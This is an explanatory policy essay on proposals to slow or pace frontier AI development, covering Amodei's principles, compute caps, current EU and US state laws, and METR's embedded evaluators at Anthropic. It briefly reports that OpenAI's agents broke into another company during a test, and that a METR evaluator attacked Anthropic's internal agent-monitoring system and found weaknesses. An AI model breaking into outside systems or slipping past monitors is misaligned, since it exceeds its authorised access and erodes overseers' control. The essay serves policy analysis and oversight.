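In its 30 November statement, OpenAI supported using perplexity alongside other tests and added two principles. The first is that developers should limit how smart AI becomes relative to people, even if they learn to align it perfectly, because people may be unable to control something far beyond their understanding. The second is that developers should have to show that their safeguards are good enough before passing each capability threshold. OpenAI thinks the test for passing the first threshold should be whether people can still monitor the models.

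Amodei published his proposals for legislation on the same day. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that he had already argued in June for mandatory testing and for giving the government the power to block dangerous models. The November essay has five principles, which Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile opinion piece, summarises in the most detail. The shorter summary in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) agrees with it.

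1. Developers would have to assess the risks of a new frontier model before training it or using it internally, as well as before release.
2. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test models for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The government could block training, internal use or release if the risk was unacceptable.
3. Every frontier developer would have to admit independent evaluators with access similar to an employee's.
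4. A significantly more capable model could not help improve future ones during a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days.
5. A qualified agency would set capability thresholds and matching safety requirements, and block models that passed a threshold without meeting the requirements.

The fifth principle is close to OpenAI's second, but it gives the decision to a public agency, which could also act before a model posed an imminent danger. Amodei wants states to be free to pass stronger laws, and he doesn't want compliance to protect a developer from lawsuits.

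thezvi supports much of this but doubts that the first two principles would have enough force, because a developer that followed the letter of the rules could write a risk assessment that revealed little. He notes that Anthropic already publishes one safety framework to comply with California's law and another that describes its own policy.

An older idea is to put every developer on the same schedule. A regulator would cap the computing power used in any training run, allow a fixed period for training and another for evaluation, and then raise the cap. Since everyone would have to wait, nobody would fall behind. Cheating would be hard to hide because the largest runs need enormous numbers of chips and a great deal of electricity.

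But a cap on computing power doesn't limit improvements in training methods. Suppose each cycle had six months of training and three of evaluation, after which the cap rose fourfold. Epoch AI estimates that methods become three times as efficient each year. At that rate, they would improve by a factor of 2.3 in nine months, and effective compute, which combines both gains, would rise about ninefold per cycle. METR was confident that growth in computing power did not explain the recent acceleration at Anthropic, so a cap might not limit the main cause.

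| Rule | What triggers the wait | What ends it | How cheating could show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity limit | A base model reaches an agreed score | A monitoring milestone, not yet defined | An outsider tests the weights on new text |
| Amodei's thresholds | A model passes a capability threshold without the required safeguards | The agency accepts the safeguards | Official tests and embedded evaluators |
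| Amodei's waiting period | A significantly more capable model appears | A fixed date, which the agency can extend | Records of which jobs used the model |
| Shared calendar | The training period ends or a run reaches the cap | The evaluation period ends | Records of chips and electricity |

The last two rules end the wait on a set date, whatever the testers have found. The other two make its length depend on the safeguards, so someone has to judge whether the safeguards work. The best rule would probably combine a minimum testing period with a requirement that an independent body accept the results before the developer goes ahead.

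### What the law requires now

As of December 2026, neither the EU's AI Act nor the state laws in California and New York require a developer to finish testing one model before training or using the next. These laws mostly require developers to write safety plans, follow them and report to the authorities. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) compares the laws as they stood in January, focusing on models that only the developer's own staff use.

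| | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Safety and Security Framework | Framework, reviewed annually | Framework, reviewed annually |
| Internal use | Apparently covered, with an exemption for pure research | Quarterly risk summaries | Quarterly risk summaries |
| Release | Detailed Model Report | Public report | Public report |
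| Serious incidents | Reports throughout the model's life | Report within 15 days | Report within 72 hours |
| Fixed waiting period | None | None | None |

The EU's Code of Practice comes closest to making developers wait. Companies that sign it promise to continue developing, releasing or using a model only if its systemic risks are acceptable, but they judge this themselves. The Code also calls for independent outside evaluators, and Illinois' SB 315 requires large developers to hire an outside auditor each year to check that they comply with the law.

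Kwon and Casper find three weaknesses in how these laws treat internal use, one of which is that the laws don't say clearly when their duties begin. California and New York cover models that developers use "extensively" inside the company but don't define the word, so a company could expand a pilot for weeks before deciding it had become extensive. The EU's rules cover systems that a company puts into service for its own use, but exempt systems built and used solely for scientific research. A model that designs its successor might seem to fit that exemption, even though its work affects every later product.

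Another problem is that the laws are written for models that change in distinct steps, while companies can keep training an internal model and connecting it to new tools. In the EU, a developer must reassess a model after a material change, but the developer decides what counts as material. Quarterly summaries are also too infrequent for the pace of AI development in 2026. At the rate Anthropic trained Models 2, 3 and 4, two new models could appear between summaries.

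The third weakness is that regulators depend on the company to tell them what models it has. Customers and researchers can examine a released model, but outsiders may not know that an internal one exists. Regulators need information to decide what to investigate, and often they can get it only by investigating. California at least protects certain employees who report dangers, but Kwon and Casper found no such protection in New York's law.

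The EU and New York have both changed their rules since January, but neither change adds a waiting period. The EU has postponed its duties for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Its separate duties on general-purpose models took effect in August 2025. New York finalised its RAISE Act this spring, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

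The penalties are also uneven. California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, far below the $50 million that a developer in the earlier table gains by going ahead alone. The EU can fine a developer of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, which would be $1.5 billion for a company with $50 billion in sales. That is large enough to affect the company's decision, but only if the law requires it to wait.

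Leading companies have signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Amodei says supports steps similar to embedded evaluators. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would go much further. It would pause advanced AI development until federal regulations were in place and permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities.

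### Evaluators inside the companies

Enforcing a rule about a developer's internal work requires someone who can see that work. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends giving independent evaluators access to a developer's systems, staff and documents, usually in its offices. Nuclear power, banking and food production already have inspectors on site.

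The first attempts were small. In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal AI agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. After the break-in at Hugging Face, staff from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They couldn't question the model involved or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data, and they had so much material to review that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

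Anthropic began a larger arrangement on 15 October. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have office space, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* adds that the six may not share their work even with METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects.

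METR can publish its findings on risks, incidents and company practices without Anthropic's approval, but Anthropic can remove information in narrow categories agreed beforehand. METR can object publicly to a removal without revealing what the company removed. Other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, for example, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August Risk Report and needs permission to publish.

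These terms should make it harder to hide a breach of a waiting period or to misstate when pretraining began. Charnock and colleagues mention that embedded evaluators could examine compliance with future pacing commitments, but they want agent monitoring, security controls and alignment covered first.

METR's November study of Anthropic's research speed shows why the right to publish matters. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR conceded the heavy redactions force the public to trust its judgement more than is ideal. But the study began before the embedded arrangement and is separate from it, as Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish explains in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). So the first embedded report will be a better test of the new terms.

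The published terms don't let METR stop a training run or a release. METR can only tell Anthropic and the public what it has found. Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which examiners work inside large banks, but those examiners report to a regulator that can give the bank orders. According to thezvi, Ajeya Cotra of METR concluded from the November study that Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own policy. Her conclusion had no automatic effect. McCandlish said the company would publish its own analysis of where it stood.

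Charnock and colleagues suggest sending serious unresolved problems first to the developer's board or a similar body, and to the government if that fails. This would help only if the last body to receive them could order the company to stop. Amodei's second and fifth principles would create such a body, but no law has yet done so.

The evaluators also depend on the developers' cooperation. Anthropic and OpenAI choose who examines them, and an organisation that publishes harsh reports may worry about not being invited back. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its work, but KSL reports that AI companies have given it access to, and free use of, their models, which it also uses for its own research. A government licence would reduce this problem if the regulator assigned the evaluators.

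### Objections to a common rule

Several critics think the largest companies would write any common rule to suit themselves. The Blaze's *America doesn't need Dario Amodei's permission to build* (2026) argues that big companies can absorb compliance costs and influence standards more easily than new competitors. Freedom Bunker quotes the start-up founder Brivael Le Pogam, who says Amodei has thought about how to align AI but not how to align the officials who could switch it off.

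How much a rule protects large companies depends on whom it covers. Hot Air reproduces a complaint that draft legislation from Anthropic defined frontier models as those trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, about 1% of what today's leading models use. California and New York set their thresholds ten times higher. If the complaint is accurate, the lower threshold would burden companies far behind the leaders. A waiting period for models that advance the frontier would instead slow the leader and give everyone else time to catch up.

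Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI says the only federal bill Anthropic's lobbyists have promoted was an industry draft that would override some state laws and let the government block a model only when catastrophic harm was imminent. Those provisions contradict Amodei's second and fifth principles. Amodei says passing his principles will be one of his main priorities, so people can judge him by the bills Anthropic supports in the next Congress.

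Other critics say the proposals are too weak. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety non-profit, thinks they would let companies get dangerously close to full recursive self-improvement. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that regulators can't reliably tell which models are dangerous, so official approval could make dangerous work look safe. Their argument is a good reason not to treat a passed test as proof of safety, but a weaker reason not to wait, since people who can't yet tell whether a model is dangerous have more reason to keep it from building another.

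The hardest objection is that an American law wouldn't slow Chinese developers, and Amodei says American models are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of theirs. In the earlier example, research for each generation took 70 days, and a 60-day wait added 12 days if each new model made research 1.25 times as fast. The American developer would then lose about 53 days of progress a year, so a six-month lead over a foreign rival that kept up the original pace would last more than three years. If each new model doubled the speed of research, the lead would last about 20 months.

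A waiting period would therefore leave limited time to negotiate. The estimate assumes that the rival can keep up the original pace by itself, which is doubtful if it learns partly from American releases. Amodei also wants to keep restrictions on selling advanced chips to China while seeking cooperation on safety, but China may not treat these as separate issues. China's state-run *Global Times* called his September essay a "Cold War playbook". President Trump also rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins".

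Developers that publish their weights make every common rule harder to enforce. Hot Air reports that Chinese companies released the weights of new leading models almost every month in 2026, and that American companies have come to rely on these models because they can be up to 30 times cheaper. Outsiders can measure a published model's perplexity without the developer's help, so cheating would be easy to detect. But nobody could enforce a waiting period after the weights are public, so for open models the wait has to come before publication.

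Delay also postpones benefits. OpenAI says AI is already helping to find treatments for diseases and defend against cyberattacks, and Amodei entered the field because he hoped it would speed up medicine. A rule that kept new models out of AI research for 60 days would still let doctors, scientists and security teams use them for other work. These users would lose some of the progress from later models, about two months' worth a year in the slower example above. Blocking release would deny them the new model itself, so regulators should need stronger evidence to do that.

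The Blaze also recalls that OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2 in 2019 because it feared fake news and spam. That model now looks primitive, and its eventual release did no great harm, so the example is a fair warning against assuming that every new model is dangerous. But OpenAI's fear then was about what people might do with its model, and the 2026 case is different because OpenAI's own agents broke into another company during a test.
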